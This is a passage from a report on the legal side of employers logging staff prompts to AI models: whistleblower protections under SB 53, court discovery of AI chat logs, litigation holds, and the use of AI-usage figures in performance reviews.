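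The developer will be in a weak position if it later dismisses the researcher, even for an unrelated reason. Under SB 53, if the researcher shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The log would help the researcher because it shows when investigators opened the draft. The developer can reduce this risk by excluding communications with regulators from the search, including drafts in AI sessions.

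Logging could also undermine a reporting channel that SB 53 requires. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, give those employees monthly updates, and send summaries to officers and directors each quarter. A researcher who asks the company's assistant to polish an anonymous report leaves its text in the log under their own name. The developer could warn staff about this on the reporting page, or offer an assistant there that keeps no log.

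These protections do not cover an insider who sends files to a rival and later calls it whistleblowing, because a rival is not on the list of protected recipients. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law, but it does not protect publishing the secret.

### When a court asks for the log

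A company that keeps a log may have to give it to an opponent in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a Delaware court decided a dispute over the South Korean publisher Krafton's purchase of Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica. Krafton had agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio did well. The court found Krafton in breach of the purchase agreement (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026, *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). The judge, Lori Will, wrote that Krafton's chief executive had "consulted an artificial intelligence chatbot to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His conversations with ChatGPT helped show why the company acted, much as Muneeb Akhter's questions to an AI tool helped show his intent.

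American courts generally treat prompts like email. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that a party to a lawsuit must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control", including those it can retrieve from a supplier's servers. The developer controls both its own log and the supplier's. An employer like the one in Hamburg, which can't open the private accounts its staff use, would probably have nothing to produce, although a court could demand the chats from the employees.

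The size of a log offers some protection against having to disclose it in a lawsuit. In September 2025 a judge refused to make the New York Times hand over about 80,000 entries from its internal AI tools, after the newspaper said that reviewing them would take more than 1,300 hours, or about a minute each. Mondaq's *Litigation Minute* reports that the judge also found them irrelevant to the case. If the developer's 1,000 staff each send 30 prompts a day over 250 working days, the log grows by 7.5 million entries a year, which would take 125,000 hours to review at the same pace. However, an opponent would more likely ask for one manager's prompts from one month, and a large log does not by itself prevent disclosure. In the same litigation, the judge later ordered OpenAI to produce millions of customers' ChatGPT logs with the user references anonymised.

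Many of the damaging entries would come from managers. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* gives the example of a supervisor who asks the assistant how to document a difficult employee before dismissing her. The employee's lawyer could later read the question aloud in court. Legal privilege would seldom help. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge refused to protect about 31 documents of a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, partly because its terms did not promise confidentiality. The judge did not decide whether exchanges on company accounts would be protected. National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) reports that in June a Texas court rejected the *Heppner* reasoning and protected most of a businessman's ChatGPT conversations about a lawsuit, because he had prepared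 them for the case. Neither ruling would protect a manager's everyday question about a member of staff, because it is not preparation for a case.

Once the developer expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant log entries. Even if it normally deletes entries after 30 days to protect privacy, it must keep the relevant ones until the case ends. Employees would seldom know that the developer had suspended deletion.

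### From security log to performance record

Employers increasingly want to know which staff use AI, and security logs already record this. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers to consider AI use when judging their staff's performance. That August Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not tried the company's AI coding tools by his deadline. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consultancy Accenture was counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and would consider regular use in promotions. The policy reportedly excluded staff in a dozen European countries.

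California's new laws would hardly restrict the San Francisco developer if it did the same. The vetoed SB 7 covered evaluations and promotions, but SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) points out. Newsom had objected that SB 7 could deprive employers of "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees". The privacy regulations on automated decisions cover pay and promotion, but not when a manager looks at a usage figure and makes their own decision. The main constraint is that the developer must tell staff why it collects the data, which it can do by adding performance reviews to its notice.

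Rewarding staff for using AI would also affect security. Those who want credit will move work from personal accounts to company ones, so the log will cover more of what they do. Some will also send pointless prompts to raise their totals, which will give investigators more to sift through. Managers need only the number of log-ins to reward use, so the developer has no reason to show them the text of prompts.
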